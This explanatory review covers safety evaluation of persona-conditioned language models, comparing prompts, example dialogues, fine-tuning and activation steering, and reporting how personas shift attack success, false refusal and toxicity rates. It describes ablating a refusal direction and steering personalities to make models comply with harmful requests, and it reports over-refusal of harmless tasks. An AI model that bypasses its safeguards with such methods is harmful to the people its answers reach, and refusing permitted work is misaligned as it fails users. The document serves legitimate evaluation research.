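# Safety evaluation methods for persona-conditioned language models

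## What a persona-conditioned model is and how its safety is measured

A large language model is a program that continues text, and its developers usually train it to respond as a helpful assistant. Many products use a more specific persona, such as a tutor, a game character or a customer-service agent with a set temperament. A persona-conditioned model is a language model that someone has made to speak or act as a given personality, social identity or character. Safety evaluators study these models because a persona can change which requests the model refuses and how much harm its answers do, as well as its tone.

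Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, define a persona as a role that describes how the user expects the model to behave, and their list of 162 includes occupations, genders and sexual orientations. A survey, *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024), repeats a division into demographic personas (a typical member of some group), character personas (a known figure, real or fictional) and individualized personas, which developers build from one person's behaviour and preferences. An individualized persona often describes the user, so "persona" can refer either to the model's role or to a description of the user. Tseng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs*, distinguish role-playing, where the persona belongs to the model, from personalization, where it belongs to the user. A model can use both at once, for example by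 taking on the persona of a patient tutor while attributing to its user the persona of a nine-year-old who is nervous about fractions.

Giving a trait to the model or to the user could change what the model refuses, and an evaluator who changes both at once cannot tell which one had the effect. The distinction also applies to the model's internals. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) extract one set of internal measurements from prompts that give the model a trait and another from prompts that give the user that trait.

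### Four ways to give a model a persona

Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, write a language model as a function that produces each new token (a word or a piece of one) from a context and the tokens so far:

w_t = f(c, w_1, …, w_{t−1})

Here f is the model and c is the context, which holds the instructions and the user's request. A developer who wants the patient tutor can change c, change f, or leave both unchanged and alter the calculation while it runs.

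The usual way to give a model a persona is the **system prompt**, an instruction that the developer places before the conversation and that the user may never see. It might describe a mathematics tutor who explains one step at a time and does not mind repeating herself. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used descriptions of about 50 words per personality. **Example dialogues** add a few sample exchanges to the prompt, such as one in which a pupil gets a fraction wrong twice and the tutor calmly tries a different drawing. The paper used five per personality, all on harmless subjects. Both methods change only c.

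**Training** changes f. The developer collects many transcripts of patient tutoring and adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, until it tutors patiently without being instructed to. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the collected transcripts. Direct preference optimization uses pairs of replies to the same pupil, one patient and one impatient, and trains the model to favour the patient one. For either method, developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small additional set.

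In **activation steering**, the developer finds a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as patience, then shifts the activations in that direction as the model writes. This changes neither the prompt nor the weights.

The four methods may not install the same persona, even if each produces something that might pass for the same tutor. Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared them on emotions and personality traits. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, their best prompt with examples produced the intended emotion in 87.3% of open-ended answers, with a fluency of 4.6 out of 5. A strong steering vector applied at every layer reached 92.4%, but fluency fell to 2.4. When a multiple-choice question asked for the model's emotional state, the steered model picked the intended emotion 33.8% of the time, compared with 100% for the prompted model. Models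 that the team fine-tuned toward extraversion did well on a multiple-choice personality questionnaire but worse on tests that scored their replies to described situations or their writing style. The measured strength of a model's persona therefore depends on the test, even before any question of safety arises.

### Activations, steering vectors and the refusal direction

Understanding steering requires some knowledge of the model's internals. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers, called activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the list has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers, each of which reads the list and adds to it. This running list is called the residual stream, and after the last layer the model uses it to predict the next token.

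Steering adds one more contribution, from outside, at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

In this formula, h is the list of activations at that layer, v is the steering vector (a list of the same length), and α is the steering coefficient, which sets how strongly the vector pushes the activations. A negative α pushes them the opposite way, which for the tutor means toward impatience.

To obtain v, a researcher runs two contrasting sets of texts through the model, patient tutoring and impatient tutoring, records the activations at the same layer, averages each set and subtracts:

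v = (average over patient texts) − (average over impatient texts)

Suppose the lists had only two entries. If the patient texts average (3, 1) and the impatient ones (1, 2), then v is (2, −1). With α at 0.5, an activation of (4, 4) becomes (5, 3.5). *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used an early version of the method that took the difference between a single pair of prompts. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) used hundreds of pairs, which makes the vector less noisy because whatever the two sets have in common, such as the subject of fractions, cancels in the subtraction.

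Subtraction keeps whatever differs between the sets, though, and this matters for safety. If the patient tutor in the sample texts also gives in to pupils more often than the impatient one, the patience vector will include some compliance, and the arithmetic can't separate the two.

Coefficients from different studies are hard to compare because researchers scale v differently. Li and colleagues scale every vector to length one before they apply α. *Persona Matters* (2026), a study of persona steering in school-style short answers, uses the raw averages, and Zhong and Li rescale to the length of a reference vector. An α of 2 may therefore steer a model weakly in one paper and strongly in another.

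The same subtraction yields the refusal direction. Zhong and Li ran 450 harmful and 450 harmless requests through their models and took the difference between the averages for the two sets, following a method from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). Arditi and colleagues had found one such direction in each of 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. Removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

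Personas and refusal are therefore both represented as directions in the same activation space, so steering along one can shift the activation along the other. If v is the persona direction and r is the refusal direction scaled to length one, steering by αv moves the activation along r by α(v · r), where v · r is their dot product. The shift is zero only if v and r are at right angles. A negative shift moves the model away from refusing, whatever the persona is meant to be like. Experiments are needed to determine how far this geometry explains a model's actual behaviour, and the answer seems to vary between models.

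Later work also complicates the idea of a single refusal direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts that models should or do decline, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. On Gemma-2-9B, Google's open-weight model, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle). Steering along any of the 11 still had much the same effect on how often the model refused, and the choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews evidence that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal. If so, a model might represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

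### What evaluators count

The commonest safety measure is the attack success rate (ASR). An evaluator sends the model a set of harmful requests, and a judge (a classifier, another language model or a person) labels each response unsafe or safe:

ASR = unsafe responses ÷ harmful requests

The term "attack success rate" (ASR) comes from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts altered to get around a model's refusals. Persona studies often send the harmful request unaltered, so an "attack" in these studies may be just a plain harmful request. Li and colleagues, for example, define ASR as the fraction of responses that the judge classifies as unsafe.

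Studies can report different quantities as ASR. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that some studies take one response per request, while others sample many and keep the most successful. If a request draws an unsafe answer one time in twenty, its expected ASR is 5% on a single attempt, but about 64% if the evaluator keeps the worst of twenty independent attempts.

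The *refusal rate* is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The *false refusal rate* is the share of harmless requests that it declines, so measuring it requires a separate set of harmless requests. *Toxicity* is insulting, hateful or demeaning language in the output. It can appear even in a reply to a harmless question, and evaluators usually score it with a classifier.

A response can be neither a refusal nor harmful, so a lower refusal rate does not necessarily mean a higher ASR. The model may discuss a dangerous subject in general terms or produce gibberish, so Zhong and Li use a third label, "degenerate", alongside refusal and compliance. *OR-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of false refusals, calls refusal a false binary on similar grounds. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) separates refusal from harm by instructing its refusal judge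 to disregard harm, so a direct and harmful answer receives the full score for answering.

The invented figures below describe two versions of the patient tutor, each tested on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

| Outcome | Tutor A | Tutor B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: unsafe answers (ASR) | 10 | 10 |
| Harmful requests: refusals (refusal rate) | 62 | 88 |
| Harmful requests: neither | 28 | 2 |
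| Harmless requests: refusals (false refusal) | 3 | 41 |

The two tutors are equally safe by ASR, but Tutor B refuses two in five pupils who make harmless requests. An evaluator who reported only ASR would miss these refusals.

Real models differ in this way too. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?" Llama-2-70b-chat fully refused 38% of them under its original system prompt and 14% without it. The model is old, but the comparison is directly relevant to personas because only the system prompt changed. Refusal rates also depend on which prompts are tested. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language benchmark, found refusal-like wording in 70.2% of Qwen3.5-397B's safe responses about illegal activities. Its queries are all risky or adversarial, so the figure can't be used to estimate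 how often the model refuses ordinary users.

Whether ASR and false refusal change together depends on what the developer does to the model. When Joad and colleagues steered three open models along refusal directions, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. But *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that dropping the explicit refusal statement from the responses in safety training reduced false refusals, with no consistent loss of safety on jailbreak-style tests. Toxicity can change independently of both. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct toward anger made its language more toxic but modestly improved its resistance to leaking private information, while steering it toward joy made jailbreaks succeed more often, so a cheerful tutor could pass a toxicity test and still be easier to jailbreak.

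### Three meanings of "a single method"

Li and colleagues argue that safety evaluation of models with personas is incomplete if it uses a single method of conditioning, such as only system prompts or only steering. On Llama-3.1-8B, a personality that was among the safest when set by a system prompt had the highest ASR of all personalities when set by steering. An evaluation can also be incomplete because it relies on one outcome measure, such as ASR without false refusal, or on one judge, whose errors carry over into the result.

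Chouldechova and colleagues provide terms for separating these. They divide a jailbreak test into the configuration of the system (which includes the system prompt), the criterion for an undesirable response, and the judge that applies the criterion. They had prompt-based attacks in mind, so placing steering and training under "configuration" stretches their scheme slightly. The separation is useful because the faults have different remedies. A judge that mislabels responses needs replacing or calibrating, but even a perfect judge doesn't help if the criterion is wrong. Their example is a test that counts a response as undesirable when it contains the word "hibiscus", which a judge could apply with complete accuracy without measuring anything about safety.

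No standard specifies which combination to use. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, found no multidimensional safety protocol that developers of leading models apply consistently. Judges, assumptions about the attacker and the number of attempts vary between organisations.

A pass also presupposes something to compare with, normally the same model without the persona, the baseline. Luz de Araujo and Roth add a stricter control, 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant", because any rewording of a prompt shifts a model's answers a little and a persona effect ought to exceed that. (In their seven models it did.)

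An evaluator who has fixed a route, a measure, a judge and a baseline can say that a persona passed. It is not yet known when a pass on one route, measure or judge predicts a pass on the others. If it always did, evaluators could rely on the easiest test, which combines a system prompt, an ASR and an automatic judge. If it never did, four routes, four measures and, say, three judges would require 48 separate results for every persona on every model, more than most evaluators could produce. Limits on access narrow the problem somewhat. Steering requires access to the model's internals, so it is less of a concern for a company that sells a model only through a chat window than for one that publishes the weights.

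## Social identities as personas: refusal and toxicity change separately

A persona can be a social identity, such as a religion, race or nationality, or a named person the model knows from its training data. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) used the system prompt to give 90 personas to ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo as of March 2023). The personas were 69 historical figures (dictators, politicians, journalists, business people and athletes), 12 ordinary names with a country attached, and nine descriptions with no name, such as "a good person" and "a bad person".

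In the main test, the team asked each persona to say something bad about more than 120 subjects, including countries, religions and professions, and drew five responses per request. The probability of responding is the share of responses in which ChatGPT answered rather than refused. Toxicity is a score from 0 to 1 from Perspective API, Google's classifier for rude and disrespectful language. The team scored toxicity when ChatGPT answered and kept the highest score for each request.

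| Persona | Probability of responding | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| A good person | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| A normal person | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Athletes | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Politicians in democracies | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Dictators | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| A bad person | 0.96 | 0.62 |

Toxicity rose up to sixfold, and response rates mostly rose with it, but the two sometimes changed separately. The "a good person" persona answered slightly more often than ChatGPT with no persona, with about half the toxicity. The athlete personas answered less often than the politicians, but their answers were more toxic. The wording of the request had a similar effect. ChatGPT answered 75% of the time when asked for something "bad" and 53% when asked for something "harmful", yet the "harmful" answers scored slightly higher for toxicity (0.30 against 0.28). When the request was neutral, ChatGPT answered almost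 every time, and more than 8% of its responses still scored above 0.5.

The size of the effect also depended on the task. When Deshpande and colleagues had the same personas complete 2,000 unfinished sentences taken from the web, the dictators scored only 0.16, compared with 0.09 for no persona. The 2023 figures come from one old model, which hardly ever refused to discuss a subject unless the request invited hostility. Later researchers have asked whether identity personas also make models refuse harmless requests, and whether refusal and toxicity change together in other models.

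### False refusals in sixteen open models

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured refusals on three harmless labelling tasks: natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), politeness and offensiveness. The 15 personas covered gender, race, religion and disability. The 16 open-weight models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and the newest were Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2.

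The team also wrote nine versions of each prompt by combining three phrasings with three answer formats. One format let the model answer freely, another asked for only the label, and the strictest also required the model to choose one of the options. Testing every combination of persona, version and text would have taken too many runs, so the team drew ten random combinations per text, which gave about 127,000 prompts for each model. The team counted refusals by matching opening phrases such as "I cannot", without a human check.

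Across models, false refusals averaged 14.7% on offensiveness, 5.6% on politeness and 1.4% on inference. The differences between models were much larger. On offensiveness, Llama-2-13B refused 87.4% of prompts, Llama-3-8B 23.5% and Llama-3.2-3B 0.1%. Gemma's rate rose from 0.2% for Gemma-7B to 13.2% for Gemma-2-9B, so newer models do not always refuse less. Among personas, "a Black person" drew the most refusals (14.7% across models and tasks), followed by "a White person" (12.3%). "A man", "a woman", "an atheist" and "an able-bodied person" were each between 4% and 5%.

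To separate these influences, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which adds up a contribution from each factor:

log(odds of refusal) = constant + persona + task + prompt version + model

The odds of refusal are the chance of a refusal divided by the chance of no refusal, so a refusal rate of 20% means odds of 0.25. Each coefficient is the difference in the logarithm of the odds between one option and a reference option. The reference options are the atheist persona, the inference task, the first prompt version and Llama-2-13B. The Black persona has a coefficient of 2.62, so for the same task, prompt version and model, its odds of refusal are about 14 times (e^2.62) as high as the atheist persona's.

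| Comparison | Coefficient | Effect on the odds of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Black persona, against atheist | 2.62 | × 14 |
| Woman, against atheist | 0.01 | none |
| Politeness task, against inference | 2.06 | × 8 |
| Offensiveness task, against inference | 4.16 | × 64 |
| Llama-3-8B, against Llama-2-13B | −3.59 | ÷ 36 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, against Llama-2-13B | −9.32 | ÷ 11,000 |
| Prompt version with the largest effect, against the first | −1.97 | ÷ 7 |

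How much fourteen times the odds raises the refusal rate depends on how often the model already refuses. If a model refuses 1% of prompts with the atheist persona, the coefficient predicts about 12% with the Black persona. If it refuses 50%, the prediction is 93%. The plain averages differ only about threefold (4.5% and 14.7%), partly because they include many models that rarely refuse with any persona.

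The model and the task matter so much because they determine how close a request is to being refused before a persona makes refusal more or less likely. Qwen2.5-32B refused nothing, so the personas showed no effect. Llama-2-13B refused about 75% of the offensiveness prompts without a persona, which left little room for an increase. The persona made the most difference in models between these extremes. Refusals rose from about 9% without a persona to 23.5% with one in Llama-3-8B, and from zero to 17.3% in Qwen1.5-32B. A second analysis, which measures how far the distribution of refusals shifts once one factor is known, gave the same ranking: model, task, persona, prompt.

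The prompt ranks last only on average, however, and in some models refusal depended almost entirely on the answer format. Qwen1.5-32B refused 52.0% of the offensiveness prompts that let it answer freely. Those prompts were a third of the total, so they account for the model's whole refusal rate of 17.3% on the task. It can hardly have refused at all when the prompt demanded only a label. The figures for Gemma-2-9B (39.7% and 13.2%) imply the same. An evaluator who tested these two models only with label-only prompts would have found no persona effect.

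The regression can't show such combinations, because it gives each persona one coefficient for all 16 models. For the same reason, it can't show that the affected groups differ between models. Qwen1.5-32B refused most often for the non-binary and transgender personas, while the Llama models with high refusal rates refused most often for the Black and White personas.

### Is it wrong to decline to speak for a group?

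Calling these refusals false assumes that the model should have answered, which is less clear given how the prompts are worded. The model is asked how a Black person or an atheist would label the text, rather than told to be one. White people disagree about whether a joke is offensive, and a model that declines to answer for all of them is arguably behaving well. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues describe five kinds of refusal, including objections that an AI has no opinions and that the text can't be judged without more context, but their keyword count combines all five.

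Some of the results fit this charitable reading. Refusals cluster in the prompts that allow long answers, where the model has room to object. The White persona draws nearly as many refusals as the Black one, which suggests that the subject of race triggers refusals more than hostility to a minority does. The comparison with no persona doesn't settle the matter either, because removing the persona also changes the question from how a group would judge a text to how the model judges it.

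Other results fit poorly with the charitable reading that models refuse because they object to speaking for groups. Such a model should refuse at similar rates for most groups, since women and atheists seem no more likely than White people to agree about what is offensive. Yet in the regression, the woman and atheist personas are indistinguishable, while the White persona has nine times the atheist persona's odds of refusal. The inference task also fits this reading poorly. Asking how a Black person would judge a point of logic is, if anything, stranger than asking what a Black person would find offensive, but models other than Llama 2 almost never refused to answer.

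The most likely explanation is that some of the refusals are defensible, but models apply whatever principle lies behind them inconsistently. The researchers did not sort the refusals by the reason the model gave, so the number of defensible ones is unknown.

The form of the prompts also limits what the study can show about users. The prompts ask about a third party, so the persona belongs to neither the model nor its user. A model that refuses to say what a Muslim would find offensive might still respond normally to a Muslim user. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues write of unfair differences in user experience, which their experiment makes plausible but doesn't test directly.

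### The 2023 design in four Chinese models

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, took the ChatGPT personas, had two native speakers revise the Chinese translations, and dropped personas unsuitable in a Chinese context. They tested Qwen-Turbo, Ernie-4.5-Turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and Hunyuan-Standard. Each persona received six kinds of request, from favourable to openly hostile, concerning each of 240 social groups in Chinese society. They collected three responses to each combination, more than 1.4 million texts in total.

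Negative personas, such as "a nasty person" or "a hateful person", raised toxicity in all four models. The increase was largest in DeepSeek and Ernie and smallest in Hunyuan. "A normal person" raised toxicity less, and "a good person" hardly changed it.

Refusal rates followed no such common pattern. Under negative personas, Qwen and Ernie refused less often than at baseline, while DeepSeek and Hunyuan refused more often. The direction of change did not depend on whether the persona was negative. Qwen's refusals fell most under "a good person", and DeepSeek's rose under good, normal and negative personas. DeepSeek with a negative persona was therefore both more cautious, as measured by refusal rate, and more harmful, as measured by toxicity score.

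In the false-refusal study, a model's starting level of refusal limited how much a persona could add. Here, that level does not appear to determine whether a persona raises or lowers refusals, since negative personas raised them in both DeepSeek, which refused least of the four models overall, and Hunyuan, which refused most. Liu and colleagues attribute the differences between models to each model's own safety mechanisms, which is plausible, but they could not examine those mechanisms from outside.

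Refusal and toxicity also vary separately with the group being discussed. Qwen, DeepSeek and Ernie were all more likely to refuse requests about disability and sexual orientation than requests about people from a particular region. Their answers about disability were less toxic than those about regions, but Qwen's and DeepSeek's answers about sexual orientation were among the most toxic of all. A high refusal rate for a group is therefore a poor predictor of how the model will treat that group when it answers.

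The study's counting rules affect some of these numbers. It treats a combination of persona, group and request as refused only if all three responses are refusals. A model that refuses 70% of the time, independently on each attempt, would have a refusal rate of 34% under this rule. For toxicity, the team took the highest score among the responses that were not refusals, so two refusals and one vicious reply count as not refused and highly toxic. The refusal classifier was trained only on Qwen's responses and may miss refusals that other models phrase differently. It might also miss refusals that a nasty persona gives in character, which would make refusals under negative personas look rarer than they were. That error can't explain DeepSeek's rise in refusals, though, because it would lower the measured rate.

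Under the persona of "a dreadful person", Ernie's toxicity on favourable requests was more than 40 times its baseline. Liu and colleagues point out that this baseline was close to zero, so the ratio exaggerates how toxic the answers were. In Hunyuan, strongly negative personas typically gave ratios of only about 1 to 1.3.

### What each measure leaves out

A refusal rate covers every request but doesn't measure what the answers contain. The toxicity scores used in these studies measure that content, but only for the requests the model answered, and a persona can change which requests those are.

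Suppose that a model without a persona answers 10 of 100 hostile requests and that 5 of the answers are hateful. With a persona it answers 80, of which 16 are hateful. The hateful share of its answers has fallen from 50% to 20%, which looks like an improvement, while the number of hateful answers has more than tripled. The quantity that matters to the people on the receiving end needs both measurements:

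hateful answers per request = (1 − refusal rate) × hateful share of answers

Figures from three commercial models show how much the first factor can vary while the second stays constant. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used personas to produce training data for hate-speech detectors, and compared refusal rates for direct requests and requests that included a persona. With a persona, the refusal rate fell from 96.2% to 29.5% for GPT-4o-mini, from 100% to 79.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, and from 100% to 87.7% for Claude-3-Haiku. The persona prompts also changed the context of the request in other ways, so it is unknown how much of the drop the persona itself caused. All three are small models, and their developers have since released newer ones.

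Six automatic judges then labelled the answers from the full set of persona prompts, half of which asked for favourable views of a group. The share of answers labelled hateful was similar for all three models, at 3.6% for GPT-4o-mini, 3.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 4.3% for Claude-3-Haiku. By that measure GPT-4o-mini was slightly safer than the other two, but it also answered 70.5% of the prompts, compared with 20.1% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 12.3% for Claude-3-Haiku. Multiplying the two rates reverses the order, giving about 25 hateful answers per thousand prompts for GPT-4o-mini, 8 for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 5 for Claude-3-Haiku.

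These counts are rough. Zhang and colleagues also report hateful shares of 6.8% and 21.3% for GPT-4o-mini, depending on the source of the personas, and they don't reconcile these with the overall 3.6%. The gap in refusals between the models is large enough to support the general point, but the exact ratio may be wrong.

Even the product of the two measures covers only offensive language. Perspective API scores how rude or disrespectful a text is, so a courteous answer that explains how to hurt someone can score close to zero. To detect that kind of harm, an evaluator has to send requests for dangerous help and judge what the answers contain.

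## Twenty-five personalities given by prompt and by steering

In *Persona Non Grata*, Li and colleagues gave the same models 25 personalities by system prompt, example dialogues and activation steering, and measured how often the models then gave dangerous help. They found that a personality's attack success rate (ASR) can depend on the method used. On Llama-3.1-8B, a conscientious and agreeable personality was among the safest under one method and the most dangerous under another.

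The personalities use the Big Five, a standard model in psychology that describes a person by five traits: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (care and self-discipline), extraversion, agreeableness (kindness and cooperation) and neuroticism (a tendency toward anxiety and other negative emotions). Li and colleagues set each trait to high, medium or low. Ten personas have one extreme trait and four medium ones, and another ten combine two or three extremes. Four more represent the "Dark Triad", psychologists' name for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, with one persona for each and one composite. The last persona has all five traits at medium and is the neutral baseline.

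The system prompts described each personality with a list of adjectives, and the example dialogues showed it in situations such as daily routines. For steering, the team built a vector for each trait from 200 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair matched in length, topic and grammar, but one was high in the trait and the other low. The team added the vector for the high end of a trait and subtracted it for the low end. For a persona with several extreme traits, the team applied the vectors for all of those traits at once.

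The roughly 380 requests came from published safety benchmarks and cover eight domains: medicine, finance and law, code and cybersecurity, misinformation, violence, privacy, discrimination, and emotional manipulation. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled each response safe or unsafe, and its labels mostly matched those of two other automatic judges.

Li and colleagues report 5,568 judged conditions on four chat models, where a condition is one persona, given by one route, tested on one domain in one run. The team ran every prompt condition three times, but the repeats add little evidence because the model always chose its most probable next token, which made the three runs almost identical. Without the repeats, there are 2,368 conditions. The confidence intervals for the prompt results (16% to 18% for Llama's system prompts, for example) appear to count all three runs, which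 would make them too narrow.

### The most harmful route differs between models

The table gives the ASR of the neutral persona under a system prompt, followed by the average ASR of the other 24 personas for each route.

| Model | Neutral persona | System prompt | Example dialogues | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3% | 17.3% | 5.9% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 10.7% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
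| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8% | 25.2% | 22.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.3% | 28.9% | 23.0% | 3.5% |

System prompts raised the average ASR on all four models, by a factor of three on Gemma and nine on Qwen3.5-9B. Steering raised it greatly on Llama, somewhat on Qwen3.5-9B and not at all on the two larger models. An evaluator using only prompts would have missed Llama's worst results, and one using only steering would have concluded that personas had no effect on Gemma.

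Example dialogues were nearly harmless on Llama and Gemma but almost as harmful as system prompts on the two Qwen models. Testing one kind of prompt therefore can't replace testing the other either, although both rank the personas in much the same order on Llama.

The low steering figures for Gemma and Qwen3.5-27B could mean that these models' safety training withstands steering, as Li and colleagues interpret them, or that steering failed to give the models any personality. The team checked only on Llama that steering produced the intended personalities. They used vectors of length one and the same steering coefficient on all four models, but a vector of fixed length changes the direction of a model's activations less when the activations are larger. Adding a vector of length 1 to activations of length 10 changes their direction by up to about 6 degrees, whereas at length 1,000 the change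 is less than a tenth of a degree. The team also steered eight consecutive layers on Llama but eight spread-out layers on the other models.

Steering appears to have left Gemma unchanged. Its ASR was between 9.5% and 11.7% for all 24 steered personas, a spread of about eight answers out of 380, and 10.7% for the unsteered neutral persona. On Llama, the ASR of steered personas ranged from 8.7% to 81.8%.

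The averages also combine domains in which the models have different weaknesses. With system prompts, Qwen3.5-9B gave unsafe answers to 46.2% of the requests about violence, compared with 22.7% for Gemma and 12.8% for Llama. On misinformation, Gemma had the highest rate at 57.8%, followed by Llama at 25.2% and Qwen3.5-9B at 13.5%. If an evaluation used only one of these domains, the model that appeared most dangerous would depend on which domain it was. The kind of unsafe answer also varied. Under steering, 56% of Llama's unsafe answers complied without hedging, while 99% of Gemma's included a disclaimer.

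### Two personas that change places on Llama

The conscientious and agreeable persona had an ASR of 3.7% on Llama under a system prompt, about the same as the neutral persona. With example dialogues, its ASR was 0.3%, the lowest of all 25 personas. Under steering, it was 81.8%, the highest. When asked for ways to plagiarize without being caught, the prompted version declined, while the steered version called plagiarism a vital part of academic and professional work and offered strategies. The ASR increased in all eight domains, least for emotional manipulation (from 2% to 54%) and most for violence (from 4% to 100%).

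Low conscientiousness alone showed the opposite pattern. Under a system prompt, it had the highest ASR of any persona on Llama, 41.4%, and tended to help in a casual, disorganized manner. Steering lowered its ASR to 29.5%, and its refusals became short and flat. An evaluator who used prompts to decide which of these two personas needed more safety work would have chosen the wrong one for a product that uses steering.

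The ten single-trait personas show how general this pattern is on Llama.

| Trait | High, prompted | Low, prompted | High, steered | Low, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 10.5% | 10.8% | 81.0% | 40.7% |
| Conscientiousness | 5.4% | 41.4% | 77.2% | 29.5% |
| Extraversion | 5.6% | 20.9% | 48.0% | 62.5% |
| Agreeableness | 2.7% | 11.3% | 72.3% | 45.3% |
| Neuroticism | 31.3% | 5.9% | 8.7% | 62.5% |

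For conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, the end of the trait that is more dangerous under prompting is less dangerous under steering. For extraversion, the same end is more dangerous under both methods. Openness makes no difference under prompting but a large one under steering, where high openness is within a percentage point of the conscientious and agreeable persona. Li and colleagues call their result a "prosocial persona paradox", but openness isn't especially prosocial. Neither is the persona that ranks third under steering, a "stoic conformist" with low openness, extraversion and neuroticism (78.5%).

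They attribute part of the pattern to geometry, since the conscientiousness vector on Llama points partly away from the refusal direction. This doesn't fully explain the results, because subtracting the vector should then make the model safer than its baseline. Instead, steering toward low conscientiousness gave an ASR of 29.5%, far above the neutral persona's 3.3%. Steering in either direction raised ASR for every trait, so some of the harm may come from adding a vector of any kind, but the study has no random-vector control to measure how much.

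Combined personas are also hard to compare with single-trait ones because their steering vectors are longer. The conscientiousness and agreeableness vectors on Llama have a cosine of about 0.44, so if each has length one, their sum has length √(2 + 2 × 0.44), or about 1.7. The same calculation gives about 2.3 for the Dark Triad composite, which uses all five vectors. Steering ASR averaged 52.8% for single-trait personas and 68.3% for personas with several extreme traits, and the longer vectors may account for some of that gap.

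Adding vectors also assumes that the traits don't interfere with each other. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites one group that reported adding vectors works when they are nearly at right angles, and another that found the Big Five directions depend on each other. The results for Qwen3.5-9B suggest that combinations can be unpredictable. Steering toward high conscientiousness gave an ASR of 3.5% and steering toward high agreeableness gave 8.0%, but steering toward both gave 23.5%. Adding low neuroticism to that pair lowered the ASR to 1.3%.

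The same model shows a partial version of Llama's reversal. Its most dangerous steered persona was a "competitive achiever" with high conscientiousness, high extraversion and low agreeableness, which had an ASR of 44.5% when steered but only 10.0% when prompted. The conscientious and agreeable persona had the third-highest steering ASR on this model and the lowest on Qwen3.5-27B.

### What the name of a personality adds

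Two of the Dark Triad personas, Machiavellianism and narcissism, have identical trait settings: medium openness, low conscientiousness, high extraversion, low agreeableness and low neuroticism. Li and colleagues kept both on purpose. The personas' system prompts name different personalities, and their example dialogues show scheming for Machiavellianism and self-importance for narcissism, so any difference in ASR comes from the wording.

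| Model | Machiavellianism, prompted | Narcissism, prompted | Each, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.5% | 35.0% | 59.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 51.3% | 39.9% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.0% | 41.7% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 43.3% | 47.0% | 3.8% |

On Llama, the wording changed ASR by 11.5 percentage points, more than the gap between the neutral persona and many of the single-trait personas. On Gemma, it had about as large an effect in the opposite direction. A safety result for one description of a narcissist may therefore not hold if a developer rewords that description.

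The equal steering results mainly serve as a check on the experiment. Both personas receive the same vectors, and the model always picks its most probable token, so the two runs are the same calculation. Different results would have meant that some persona wording remained in the steered prompts.

Wording may also explain an odd result for "calm authority", a persona with high conscientiousness, high agreeableness and low neuroticism. None of these traits is dangerous when prompted alone. On Gemma, ASR was 14.5% for low neuroticism, 12.3% for high conscientiousness and high agreeableness together, and 47.8% for all three traits. ASR also rose on both Qwen models, from 7.5% to 37.2% on the smaller and from 6.8% to 43.5% on the larger. Either the traits interact strongly in a prompt, or the description conveys something the trait settings leave out, such as a sense of being in charge.

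### What the controls rule out

Li and colleagues tested whether activation steering looked more dangerous on Llama only because the steering was too strong. They steered five personas at five strengths, ranging from 0.25 to 2 times the coefficient used in the main study.

| Strength, relative to the main study | Average ASR | Rank correlation with system prompts | Published p |
|---|---|---|---|
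| 0.25 | 11.3% | −0.9 | 0.037 |
| 0.5 | 33.8% | −0.9 | 0.037 |
| 1 | 54.8% | −0.8 | 0.104 |
| 1.5 | 66.9% | −0.6 | 0.285 |
| 2 | 70.2% | −0.5 | 0.391 |

A negative correlation means that personas with higher ASR under prompting tend to have lower ASR under steering. The order was most clearly reversed at the weakest steering settings, and the conscientious and agreeable persona's ASR never fell below that of the low-conscientiousness persona. Excessive steering strength therefore can't have caused the reversal among these five personas.

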